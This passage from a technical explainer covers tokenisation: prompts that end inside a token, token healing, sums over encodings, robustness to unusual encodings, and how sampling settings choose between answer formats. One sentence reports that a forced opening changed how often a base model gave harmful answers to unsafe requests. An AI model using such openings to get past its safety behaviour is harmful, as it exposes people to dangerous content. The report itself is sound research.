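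The sentences came from a translation dataset and the code from a set of short Python problems. The researchers used every suitable split, which gave about 500 to 5,900 test cases per model. They recorded whether the model's most likely output completed the broken token correctly, and how much probability the correct next token lost. The last column below converts the average loss in log-probability into a factor, assuming natural logarithms.

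| Model | Text | Accuracy at a token boundary (%) | Accuracy inside a token (%) | Probability divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Chinese | 93.9 | 15.4 | 1,800 |
| Hunyuan-4B | Chinese | 94.0 | 16.4 | 1,100 |
| Qwen3-32B | German | 89.5 | 16.4 | 740 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | German | 88.4 | 27.1 | 65 |
| OLMo2-7B | German | 85.2 | 22.4 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-4B | German | 96.6 | 17.8 | 480 |
| Mistral Nemo | German | 89.0 | 17.8 | 63 |
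| Qwen3-32B | Code | 88.5 | 5.1 | 1,900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code | 99.2 | 5.2 | 930 |
| OLMo2-7B | Code | 99.3 | 6.7 | 940 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Code | 99.6 | 4.0 | 10 |
| Mistral Nemo | Code | 99.8 | 5.0 | 1,000 |

Gemma's accuracy on code collapses even though the correct token keeps about a tenth of its original probability. This loss is enough to make the prediction wrong if another token becomes the most likely.

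Some of the errors would be harmless outside a copying test. Qwen3-32B left out 一个 ("a") after 它是 ("it is"), for example, and the sentence was still acceptable. Others change the meaning. When a German prompt stopped after *Stein* (stone), the same model wrote *platten* instead of *stufen*, turning stone steps into stone slabs. It completed the word correctly when the prompt stopped two letters earlier, at *Ste*. In code, models often inserted a space or skipped a character, and either error can break a program.

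Accuracy also fell on translation and code completion, by between 31 and 71 points, even though several continuations may be acceptable in those tasks. These figures all come from prompts chosen because they end inside a token, so the average effect on Chinese or German prompts would be smaller.

In each model family that came in several sizes, the larger models lost at least as much accuracy and probability as the smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger model has learned more thoroughly how the tokeniser splits text, and therefore gives "g" a lower probability after "␣process" and "in". This is a hypothesis, but it agrees with the example of the A's and B's, where the perfect model does worst.

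### Token healing

The simplest remedy is to back up a little and let the model choose the last token again. Lundberg and Ribeiro call this token healing, and it has four steps:

1. Encode the prompt.
2. Remove the last token, but keep its text.
3. Choose the next token only from those that begin with the removed text.
4. Generate the rest as usual.

In the proverb, the method removes the lone space and then considers only tokens that start with a space. The most likely is "␣one", and the model completes the proverb as before. The third step requires control over which tokens the model may choose. *Token healing*, from the documentation of the Guidance software library, which offers the method, says that the method needs direct access to the model and lists support for only two ways of running one.

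Removing one token is sometimes not enough. GPT-2 encodes "Hello, worl" as "Hello", ",", "␣wor" and "l". Token healing removes the "l" and requires the next token to begin with "l", but because the context now ends in "␣wor", the most likely choice is "l" again. The model then produces "Hello, worlwide". The method would have to remove two tokens to reach "␣world".

In *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation*, Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024) therefore back up until no token in the vocabulary could cover all the removed text. They tested this with a tokeniser that skips the usual pre-splitting, so its tokens can run across spaces and line breaks. A model with this tokeniser solved 0.1 percent of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, on the first attempt without healing and 18.8 percent with it. For two models with ordinary tokenisers, healing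 changed the score by only 0.2 percentage points, presumably because the prompts already ended at a token boundary.

Even with the right distance, healing can exclude the correct tokens. Phan and colleagues use a toy vocabulary in which the encoder splits "yummy" into "yum" and "my". Healing removes "my" and can then choose only "my" or "myu". If the full text is "yummyum", the correct tokens are "yum", "m" and "yum", but healing cannot produce them because "m" is shorter than the removed "my". A correct method has to compare all the places where the last token might begin.

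### Summing over every covering sequence

Probability theory already says what the answer should be:

P(completion | prompt) = P(output begins with prompt + completion) / P(output begins with prompt)

Here "begins with" refers to the decoded text, whatever tokens produced it. One could generate complete texts and discard those that don't begin with the prompt, but that would take far too long. Vieira and colleagues instead collect the token sequences that could produce the prompt, which they call its covering. A sequence belongs to the covering if its text begins with the prompt but would fall short of the prompt's end without the last token, so only that token can run past the end.

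In GPT-2, the complete covering of "Hello, worl" has 36,608 members. The table shows five of the seven most likely, with their shares of the total probability.

| Tokens | Share |
|---|---|
| "Hello", ",", "␣world" | 0.9820714 |
| "Hello", ",", "␣worldwide" | 0.0070749 |
| "Hello", ",", "␣worldview" | 0.0000369 |
| "Hell", "o", ",", "␣world" | 0.0000225 |
| Most likely sequence that ends exactly at "worl" | 0.0000179 |

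Prompting a model in the usual way uses a sequence of the kind in the last row, which has less than 1/50,000 of the probability. The correct method is to sample a member of the covering in proportion to its share of the probability, then generate further tokens as normal. About 98% of the time, the text will continue from "␣world".

Coverings also give the probability of the next character. The probability of a "d" after "Hello, worl" is the total for the covering of "Hello, world" divided by the total for the covering of "Hello, worl". Character probabilities calculated this way obey the chain rule across the prompt boundary. In the proverb, the probability of "␣one" is the probability of the space times that of "one" after the space. If the product is about 0.98, the probability of "one" after the space must be at least that high, since the probability of the space can't exceed 1.

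### Making the sum affordable

A covering can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Vieira and colleagues build it one character at a time, keeping only the K most likely groups of token sequences at each step. Sequences in the same group differ only in a partly used last token. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text. With Llama-3.2-1B, their program processed 115 bytes a second at K = 2, 65 at K = 8 and 5 at K = 128. Raising K above 8 generally reduced the error little further, so a small K seems to be enough for models that concentrate their probability on a few encodings.

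Phan and colleagues shrink the covering in another way, by leaving out non-canonical sequences. Once the starting point of the last token is fixed, the text before it has only one canonical encoding. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the prompt:

1. Pick a point where the last token could begin, starting with the final character.
2. Encode everything before that point with the ordinary encoder.
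3. Find every token that begins with the rest of the prompt.
4. Keep the combinations that are canonical, and compute their probabilities.
5. Move the starting point back and repeat, then add up the results.

For example, if the last token of "Hello, worl" begins at the space, the text before it is "Hello," and the possible last tokens include "␣world" and "␣worldwide".

ByteSampler, the method of Hayase and colleagues, also keeps only canonical sequences, and arranges them in a tree. Each BPE token depends on only a limited amount of the text after it, so all the sequences share the same tokens until near the end of the prompt, where the tree splits into a few short branches. Checking the branches is quick because, under BPE merges, a sequence is canonical exactly when each neighbouring pair of tokens is canonical.

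They estimated how many tokens each method requires per passage, using 10,000 random passages of 100 characters, about 80 percent of which ended in the middle of a word. Normal encoding took 23.5 tokens on average. A complete covering would have taken about 2 × 10³⁰. The method of Phan and colleagues needed 73.0, or 25.6 if the software reused earlier computations, and ByteSampler needed 24.2.

Whitespace complicates these methods for the same reason it complicates encoding. OLMo 2's encoder turns two spaces into one token, but if a zero follows, it returns two separate space tokens and then the zero. Two separate space tokens are therefore non-canonical on their own but become canonical when a zero follows. Hayase and colleagues' method keeps both possibilities until the next characters determine which is canonical. The earlier method of Phan and colleagues assumes that such cases don't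 occur, so it doesn't work with most tokenisers of this type. ByteSampler supports most open models, but exceptions include Gemma and Kimi K2.

Both groups call their methods exact, but the methods leave out the probability that real models assign to non-canonical sequences. Vieira and colleagues' complete sum includes it.

### How the remedies compare

Xu and colleagues found that ByteSampler scored 100 percent on the repeat-after-me test for every model and type of text they tried it on. Token healing scored 98 to 99 percent on Chinese, 83 to 91 percent on German and 94 to almost 100 percent on code. For Qwen3-32B, ByteSampler needed about one extra run of the model per prompt on average. Its results were even better than those from prompts that stopped at a token boundary, because it used the characters those prompts left out.

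Copying is an easy task, and its prompts all ended at the end of a word or punctuation mark. In a harder test, Hayase and colleagues cut 100,000 documents at random points and had models predict the next character, using OLMo2-1B for English and Qwen3-1.7B for Chinese. "Extra tokens" means the average number of tokens needed beyond ordinary prompting.

| Method | English accuracy (%) | Extra tokens | Chinese accuracy (%) | Extra tokens |
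|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 29.5 | 0 | 32.8 | 0 |
| Back up one token (token healing) | 71.6 | 0.43 | 49.2 | 1.82 |
| Back up two tokens | 76.3 | 0.53 | 49.6 | 2.98 |
| Back up four tokens | 75.4 | 1.08 | 49.0 | 5.30 |
| ByteSampler | 81.6 | 1.72 | 52.7 | 1.60 |

Backing up four tokens was slightly worse than backing up two. The paper suggests that the model then often rebuilds the end of the prompt from unusual tokens, which harms its later predictions.

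In code editing, the gap between the remedies was smaller. Phan and colleagues had Meta's code model CodeLlama-7b fill in missing stretches of Python. One common prompt format puts the code after the gap first and the code before it last, so the model continues from a line that may stop inside a token. The model solved 45.0 percent of the problems with this format and greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. Two backtracking methods raised this to 62.7 and 63.0 percent, and byte-level prediction to 63.9 percent. Token healing therefore provides most of the benefit here, and an exact method matters more when a prompt can stop anywhere.

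### Turning a token model into a byte model

If we group the token sequences in a covering by the next byte after the prompt and add up the probabilities in each group, we get a next-byte distribution. Repeating this after each new byte makes a token model behave like a byte model, without any further training. When Hayase and colleagues did this with OLMo2-1B, its loss was 0.87 bits per character, almost the same as its 0.85 with ordinary tokens. Its loss was 6.94 bits per character when it predicted characters from a directly encoded prompt.

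Generating a whole text byte by byte is slower, since most tokens contain several bytes. Anyone who only wants to repair the end of a prompt can choose a covering sequence once and then generate normally. Byte probabilities also allow models with different vocabularies to be combined. Hayase and colleagues averaged the next-byte probabilities of three small models, and the combination outperformed the best single model on five of seven tasks.

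Working with bytes could also help one model learn from another with a different tokeniser, but the full calculation takes a lot of computation when repeated over a large training set. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) uses a shortcut that gives exact probabilities for the first byte of each token and approximate ones for the rest. For example, if the text continues with the token "isu", the shortcut leaves out the possibility that the model would write "is" and then a separate token beginning with "u", because including it would take another run of the model.

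In all these conversions the original model still computes with tokens, but it can instead be retrained to work with bytes. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converted existing token models into byte-level ones that remained competitive on standard benchmarks. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) did so for a model with 27 billion parameters, reducing its text vocabulary to the 256 possible bytes. Many byte-level models, including Bolmo, group bytes into larger patches internally. Hayase and colleagues caution that, depending on the design, a prompt that ends inside a patch may cause similar problems.

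## One text, many token sequences

A text has non-canonical encodings even when no prompt boundary cuts a token in half. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. With a vocabulary of "a", "b", "c", "ab", "ca" and "cab", the string "cab" has four encodings: "cab", "ca" + "b", "c" + "ab", and "c" + "a" + "b".

The number of possible encodings grows exponentially with the length of a text because the counts for separate words multiply. Ten words with four encodings each can be encoded in 4¹⁰ ways, about a million. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 52 encodings of the word "Tokens" with Llama 2's vocabulary, and more than 10²⁶⁷ encodings of their own abstract.

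### The probability of a string

A model can produce a string through any of its encodings, so the probability of the string is a sum:

P(text) = Σ p(t), over all token sequences t that decode to the text

The marginal probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of every token sequence that decodes to it. Evaluators usually encode the text and score only the canonical sequence, the one the tokeniser produces, which is one term of the sum. The other terms are positive, so the canonical score is a lower bound on the marginal probability.

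The canonical encoding's probability can be close to the string's total probability or far below it. For "Tokens", Llama 2 puts nearly all the probability on the canonical encoding. But Gemma's encoder splits "␣tongueless" into three tokens that don't follow the boundary between "tongue" and "less". Geh and colleagues found that this encoding has 47.4 percent of the word's probability, while "␣tongue" + "less" has 51.8 percent. In an extreme case, the odd word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical encoding has 0.04 percent and another split has 99.48 percent.

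Whitespace and punctuation can have the same effect. Vieira and colleagues used GPT-2 to score the start of a WikiText article about the actor Robert Boulter. WikiText is a dataset of Wikipedia articles that puts spaces around punctuation and writes some hyphens as "@-@". GPT-2 gave the canonical encoding only 2.7 percent of the passage's probability, the fourth-highest share among the encodings they found. The others mostly divide the runs of line breaks differently, or separate a space from the mark after it.

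### Why the sum is hard to compute

A compact graph can represent all the encodings of a text. Its nodes are positions in the string, each edge is a token from one position to a later one, and every path from start to finish is an encoding. If each token's probability depended only on the token before it, an algorithm could add up the paths' probabilities efficiently by merging paths that reach the same place. But a language model's prediction depends on all the earlier tokens. The model may give "b" one probability after "ca" and another after "c" + "a", so it has to score the two paths separately.

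Geh and colleagues proved that computing the sum is #P-hard, and that deciding whether any encoding exceeds a given probability is NP-complete. So no efficient algorithm can do either for every possible model, unless some widely held conjectures in computer science are false. Their proofs translate a logic puzzle into a string, with different encodings of a stretch of text standing for "true" and "false". These are worst-case results, but the search was also slow in practice. When they looked for the most likely encoding of an ordinary English sentence, the search time grew exponentially with the number of words, although the answer was always the canonical encoding.

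Researchers therefore estimate the sum by importance sampling. They draw encodings from an easy-to-sample proposal distribution q and average the ratio p(t) / q(t). Suppose a string has two encodings with probabilities 0.03 and 0.01, and each has probability 0.5 under q. The ratios are 0.06 and 0.02, and their average is 0.04, the correct sum. With a real text, the estimate is good only if samples from q often include the encodings that contribute most to the sum.

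### How much the sum adds

*You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (Cao and Rimell, 2021) argued for scoring a text by the summed probability of its encodings. Cao and Rimell trained models on English and German news and sampled 128 encodings of each test document. Summing over encodings barely changed perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, on news like the training data, but lowered it by up to 1.9 percent on English scientific abstracts and 0.9 percent on German web text. The drop on the abstracts, from 179.2 to 175.9, corresponds to a reduction of less than 0.4 percent in the loss itself.

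Their method relied on a tokeniser that assigns probabilities to encodings, which BPE does not do. Chirkova and colleagues built a proposal distribution from the language model itself, so they could test GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows how much the sum lowered the loss compared with the canonical score. The last column converts the difference to bits per 1,000 characters, where each bit is a factor of two in probability.

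| Model | Text | Fall in loss (%) | Bits per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | News | 0.30 | 2.8 |
| GPT-2 | Wikipedia | 0.45 | 5.0 |
| GPT-2 | Twitter | 1.56 | 30.7 |
| GPT-2 | Transcribed speeches | 1.99 | 20.4 |
| BLOOM | French | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| BLOOM | Urdu | 1.00 | 8.8 |
| BLOOM | Basque | 1.31 | 16.3 |
| BLOOM | C++ code | 0.98 | 5.9 |

Most gaps in the full results were about half a percent or less. Common words contribute almost nothing, because in about 90 percent of the word-sized pieces of Wikipedia text, the method picked the canonical encoding with a probability above 0.999. The exceptions were mostly long, rare words such as "temnospondyls".

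A small percentage can still be a large factor for a long text. Five bits per 1,000 characters means that the true probability of a 1,000-character Wikipedia passage is about 32 times its canonical score. For a 20-character answer, the same rate adds only about 7 percent. This fits Geh and colleagues' estimates for strings from OpenBookQA, which were never meaningfully above the canonical probability. Someone who scores short answers can usually ignore the other encodings, at least if the answers contain no very unusual words.

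Vieira and colleagues tested four newer models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and found that their character-level method, which sums over encodings, compressed text significantly better than canonical scoring. Geh and colleagues raised accuracy on question-answering benchmarks by using a weighted combination of canonical and non-canonical scores. The unweighted sum was almost the same as the canonical score and did not produce the gain, so the less likely encodings seem to carry some useful information about which answer is right.

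The alternatives add so little partly because models copy exact tokens. Cao and Rimell measured the loss on words that occurred more than once in a document. In held-out news, the average loss was 4.19 at a word's first appearance, 2.59 when it was repeated in the same tokens, and 16.69 when it was repeated in different tokens. If these losses use natural logarithms, changing the tokens typically made a repeated word about a million times less likely. Encodings that split a repeated word inconsistently therefore have very little probability, although they make up most of the possible encodings.

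### Forbidding non-canonical output

Instead of adding up the encodings, a developer can stop the model from producing the non-canonical ones. Vieira and colleagues define the canonicality rate Z as the probability that a complete output of the model is canonical:

Z = Σ p(t), over all canonical token sequences t

Now discard every non-canonical output and rescale the rest so that their probabilities sum to one. The new model g is

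g(t) = p(t) / Z if t is canonical, and 0 otherwise

For any canonical sequence, −log g(t) = −log p(t) − (−log Z). The encoder always turns test texts into canonical sequences, so the loss on every text falls by exactly −log Z. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a model is from the true distribution, falls by the same amount. With Z = 0.5 and logarithms to base 2, each falls by one bit per text, regardless of the text's length.

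They estimated Z from 2,000 samples per model. The table gives the loss in bits per text on news from the Penn Treebank and on WikiText. "Global" is the model g. The values of Z are approximate because they follow from the differences.

| Model | Z | News, ordinary | News, local | News, global | WikiText, ordinary | WikiText, local | WikiText, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.27 | 201.0 | 200.7 | 199.1 | 369.2 | 367.0 | 367.3 |
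| GPT-2 large | 0.44 | 189.4 | 188.9 | 188.2 | 320.8 | 319.1 | 319.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | 165.0 | 165.0 | 164.2 | 264.6 | 262.0 | 263.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 161.5 | 161.5 | 160.1 | 248.2 | 245.8 | 246.8 |

These rates can be low even though the canonical encoding has nearly all the probability of most words, because a single slip makes a whole output non-canonical when Z is calculated. If a model slips once in a thousand tokens on average, only about 37 percent of its 1,000-token outputs are free of slips. Geh and colleagues found that the canonical share of generated texts falls as the texts get longer, and that most of the non-canonical ones contain code or languages other than English. GPT-2's rate was still falling at 1,024 tokens, where Vieira and colleagues cut its outputs off, so its true Z is lower than the value in the table. Both groups sampled without a prompt, and a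 model has far fewer chances to slip in a short answer to a question.

The simplest way to sample from g is to generate complete outputs and discard the non-canonical ones. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, or nearly four for GPT-2 small. The "local" method is faster. At each step it removes the tokens that would make the output non-canonical and rescales the probabilities of the others, which needs only a quick check of each possible token against the one before it. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) uses the same kind of step-by-step rescaling to address the problem that the same text can have different prices when a provider charges by the token.

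Local rescaling changes the odds between canonical outputs. Suppose a model starts with A or B with equal probability, and half of the probability after A, but none after B, goes to non-canonical continuations. The canonical outputs that start with A then have a total probability of 0.25, and those that start with B have 0.5. The global method keeps this one-to-two ratio. The local method makes the totals equal because it moves A's lost probability to A's canonical continuations.

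Vieira and colleagues prefer the global method in principle because it preserves the odds, and it did better on the news text for all six models they tested. On WikiText, the local method did better for five of the six. The gains from both methods are small, with the global method's between about 0.3 and 1 percent of the loss. The experiments measured probabilities rather than the quality of the generated text. They also built the restriction into GPT-2 before fine-tuning it, so that the model no longer had to learn which sequences are canonical. This lowered the loss by at most 0.3 bits per text compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

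Even the global method changes the odds between strings. It preserves the odds between canonical sequences, but a string's original probability also included its non-canonical encodings. "Hypnopaturist" would lose almost all of its probability, while a common word would lose hardly any. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may disadvantage rare or unconventional spellings.

### Reading unusual encodings

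Models rarely produce a non-canonical encoding of a common word, but they can often read one. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on questions from 20 English benchmarks, either splitting the canonical tokens further at random or using a separate token for each character. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) ran similar tests in 27 languages, with random encodings drawn from all possible ones. The table shows the average performance loss relative to the canonical encoding.

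| Languages | Model | Random encoding (%) | Single characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| English | Llama 3.1 8B | 12.3 | 20.6 |
| English | OLMo 2 7B | 26.9 | 38.0 |
| 27 languages | Qwen3-8B | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| 27 languages | Gemma 3 12B | 9.9 | 20.9 |
| 27 languages | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8 | 41.0 |

The smaller losses are impressive because the models had almost never seen such inputs in training. But the averages somewhat overstate how well the models did, since a model that guesses still gets some multiple-choice questions right. When the text was split into single characters, OLMo 2's accuracy on COPA fell from 93.8 to 60.2 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent.

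Llama 3.1 8B, tested in both studies, lost about twice as much in the multilingual one. The tasks and the method of choosing encodings also differed, so language may not explain the whole gap. But within their own results, Ghosh and Jyothi found that models were less robust in languages whose words the tokeniser already breaks into many pieces. They left nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, out of the main comparison because Qwen's canonical encoding already splits their text almost into single characters. Fine-tuning on a mixture of encodings made the models more robust, and doing so in English alone also helped in other languages.

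The two studies disagree about which tasks are most affected. Zheng and colleagues found that models did better when they wrote a short answer than when they picked an option. They suggest that the model's own output, which is normally canonical, gives it a more familiar context as it writes. Ghosh and Jyothi found that short-answer tasks were generally more sensitive.

Some unusual encodings work better than the canonical one. Llama 3.1's encoder groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into "100", "000" and "0". Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, as "1", "000" and "000", which keeps the thousands and millions in separate tokens. This raised accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. Single-character tokens raised accuracy on choosing the right description of a piece of code from 68.6 to 82.9 percent, and on counting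 letters from 66.5 to 73.5 percent.

### Where the robustness comes from

Base models, by contrast, produced garbled text such as "I aam glade tio hear" when Zheng and colleagues gave them prompts split into single-character tokens, though the text sometimes still related to the question. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model on example instructions and responses.

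To find out which part of this training matters, they fine-tuned a small Llama model in several ways and measured the share of common English words in its output. The share was 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.07 when they removed the markers between the instruction and the response, and 0.18 when they kept the markers but replaced the instruction with the first part of the response. The model apparently needs to learn that the prompt and the response are separate turns, so that the response doesn't have to continue the prompt's style.

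Their explanation is that models interpret an oddly encoded word correctly but treat it as a misspelling. A base model then continues the text with more misspellings, while an instruction-tuned model writes a normal reply. In one test of this idea, Llama 3.1 8B had to repeat oddly encoded words and correct any typos. It was right more than 90 percent of the time both before and after instruction tuning. In another, it had to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but oddly encoded. It scored 48 percent before tuning and 56 percent after, close to guessing.

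Behaviour learned in training on canonical encodings may not carry over fully to unusual encodings of the same text.

### Re-encoding as a way to sample

In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave OLMo 2 7B programming problems in canonical and random encodings, and compared the vectors that each layer computed at the last token of the prompt. As pretraining went on, the vectors from different encodings moved closer together in every layer they plotted except the last, where they moved apart. The convergence was incomplete, and some of it may reflect only a change in the vectors' length, because the last layer just normalises the output of the one before it.

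These differences can change the answer. Jain and colleagues used this to generate varied attempts at the same problem:

1. Draw k random encodings of the prompt.
2. Run the model on each one, always taking the most likely next token.
3. Count the problem as solved if any of the k answers is correct.

Any variety in the answers comes from the encoding, because nothing else is random and the text of the prompt never changes. On HumanEval, the success rate rose with k, and re-encoding solved a few problems that ordinary random sampling from the canonical prompt missed, but ordinary sampling solved more overall. Adding random typos to the prompt also beat re-encoding, which suggests that a visible change to the text affects the model more than a change of tokens alone. Re-encoding also usually makes the prompt longer, so it was the least efficient of the three methods per prompt token.

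They also repeated the test at different stages of training. Success rates on re-encoded and canonical prompts rose together, and both jumped at supervised fine-tuning. This is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' account of when the robustness appears, but the model also got better at programming at that stage, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### When a model replaces a word with itself

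A model can also repeat a word from its input using different tokens. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) tested this in *Say Anything but This* with more than 11,000 trials on open models from four families. They put brackets around 5 percent of the content words in news articles and told the models to replace those words and leave everything else alone. Sometimes a model returned the same word in different tokens, such as "un" + "bel" + "ievable" for the single token "unbelievable", or "H" + "IV" for "HIV".

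The researchers call these cases phantom edits. They think the model treats the new tokens as a new word and so "believes" it has followed the instruction. Larger models also made phantom edits.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the examples suggest. In about 72 percent of the analysed cases from Gemma 3 4B, the model swapped one single token for another. Two different tokens seldom stand for the same string, and the paper attributes these swaps mainly to forms with and without a leading space, such as "February" and "␣February". The brackets alone could cause this. A word right after an opening bracket has no space in front of it, so if the model copies the word and drops the brackets, "␣February" is the normal token for its new position. The model would then have failed to replace the word, but not because it mistook a different encoding for an edit.

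In about 20 percent of the cases, the output used more tokens than the input, which makes these cases better candidates for true re-encodings. But the output alone can't show whether the model treated the new tokens as a different word or copied the word in an unusual way.

Ayoobi and colleagues then blocked the token IDs that had appeared in phantom edits. The rate of phantom edits fell to between 0 and 5 percent, and most models also left fewer words unchanged. They conclude that the models could already find replacements and that the alternative encodings had interfered. But blocking these tokens also removes some of the ways to write the original word, which makes a different word more likely whatever caused the original failure. A fairer test would compare these results with those from blocking the word's canonical tokens.

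## What sampling does with competing formats

A model gives some probability to every format of an answer, but each run produces only one completion. Ordinary sampling draws one token at a time and never revises earlier ones, so the first token where two formats differ decides between them. Once the model has drawn "␣B" after "Answer:", it can no longer put the letter on a new line. Every later token depends on that choice, so a meaningless formatting choice can change the rest of the response.

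### One line break or two

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Olmo-3-7B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI, on competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. Most responses began with a single token that ended the prompt's last sentence with a full stop and added one or two line breaks. Responses with two line breaks in that token were right 71.6 percent of the time, compared with 24.8 percent for those with one.

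The model might have used double line breaks more often on easier problems, so the researchers also forced the opening and let the model write the rest.

| Forced opening | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 4,779 |
| Full stop, one line break | 26.2 | 3,528 |
| Full stop, two line breaks | 76.6 | 6,488 |
| Full stop, one line break, "Okay" | 70.6 | 8,519 |
| Full stop, two line breaks, "Okay" | 76.9 | 6,700 |
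| "␣Okay" | 74.9 | 7,297 |

The line breaks seem to matter mostly because they change which word is likely to come next. After two line breaks, 95 percent of the unforced responses continued with "Okay" and worked through the problem. After one, the most common next words were "Answer" and "Problem", and those responses were right only 14 percent and 1 percent of the time, respectively. Extra length doesn't explain the whole gain, since some other openings led to responses that were about twice as long as the "Okay" ones but did worse than responses with no forced opening.

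The link between "Okay" and reasoning comes at least partly from the data used in one late training stage, where the word opens 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning examples. Wang and colleagues repeated a shorter version of that stage with "okay" replaced by "chicken". Accuracy when the model was forced to begin its response with "Chicken" rose from 2.4 to 37.2 percent.

The same kind of change affected safety. The base model produced harmful responses to unsafe requests 42.4 percent of the time after "␣Okay,", but 0.2 percent of the time after a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". These effects vary a lot between models. Wang and colleagues found no opening that helped Llama-3.1-8B, and the instruction-tuned version of Olmo gained only 1.6 points on MATH-500.

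A line break can also affect whether a model trained to reason does so at all. DeepSeek's R1 models write their reasoning between opening and closing tags. DeepSeek tells users that the models sometimes write the opening tag, two line breaks and then the closing tag, which skips the reasoning and can harm performance. It recommends forcing every response to start with the opening tag and a single line break.

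The note contains no measurements or explanation of why this works. One possible reason is the prompt boundary problem. If the vocabulary has a single token for two line breaks, the forced single line break rules out that token.

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Think*, found that a little more punctuation can undo the effect. When they added an ellipsis and another line break after the forced opening tag and line break, an R1-style model with 1.5 billion parameters sometimes closed the block at once. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 48.6 to 44.2 percent, and its average response shrank from 10,633 to 7,453 tokens. It skipped the reasoning about as often on hard problems as on easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

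### Greedy decoding, temperature, top-k and top-p

Developers rarely sample from a model's probabilities exactly as they are. The simplest alternative is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Temperature instead divides every logit by a number T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. A temperature below 1 widens the relative gaps between probabilities, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

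In this invented example, only four tokens can follow "Answer:", and all of them lead to the answer B.

| Setting | "␣B" | Line break | "B" | "(" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.913 | 0.075 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.490 | 0.262 | 0.166 | 0.083 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.778 | 0.222 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.95 | 0.714 | 0.204 | 0.082 | 0 |

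Temperature makes a minority format rarer or more common but never removes it. Top-k and top-p can remove it, while leaving the ratios between the surviving formats unchanged. Whether a format survives depends only on its rank under top-k, and on the total probability of the tokens ranked above it under top-p.

Losing a format does no harm if the odds between answers are the same in every format. Otherwise, the sampling setting also changes the answers, which is why greedy decoding gives C in the earlier example even though B has the higher total. Similarly, for Olmo-3-7B on a sample of training problems, the full stop with two line breaks ranked second on average, so greedy decoding will often miss one of the best openings.

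### Sharpening tokens or whole completions

A low temperature favours likely tokens one step at a time, so it can favour an opening that leads only to unlikely completions. Suppose format X starts with probability 0.4 and has one possible ending, while format Y starts with probability 0.6 and has three equally likely endings. Each complete Y output then has probability 0.2. Greedy decoding picks Y, although the complete X output is twice as likely as any complete Y output.

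At temperature 0.5, the probabilities are squared and rescaled. Squaring the first-token probabilities gives X a share of

0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.16 / 0.52 ≈ 0.31

Squaring the probabilities of whole completions gives it

0.4² / (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.16 / 0.28 ≈ 0.57

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the second version the power distribution and prove that low-temperature sampling doesn't produce it. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all the completions that follow a token, then raises the total to the power α = 1/T. The power distribution raises each completion's probability to the power α before adding, so it favours tokens that lead to a few very likely completions over tokens that lead to many unlikely ones.

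Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where a token can look promising but lead only to poor continuations. It can be a disadvantage when completions differ only in format. Suppose X is the answer B, and Y's three endings give the answer C followed by a full stop, a line break or neither. The model answers C 60 percent of the time, but squaring the probabilities of whole completions reduces this to 43 percent because each variant is squared separately. Per-token temperature raises it to 69 percent. If the variants of C differed at the first token instead, per-token temperature would also give 43 percent. Neither method adds up the probabilities of an answer's variants before sharpening.

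Sampling from the power distribution exactly would require a sum over all possible completions. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. Generate a stretch of text.
2. Pick a random position and regenerate everything after it.
3. Compare the old and new versions by their probabilities raised to the power α, correcting for how likely the regeneration was to produce each one.
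4. Keep the new version with a probability that depends on this comparison, and repeat.

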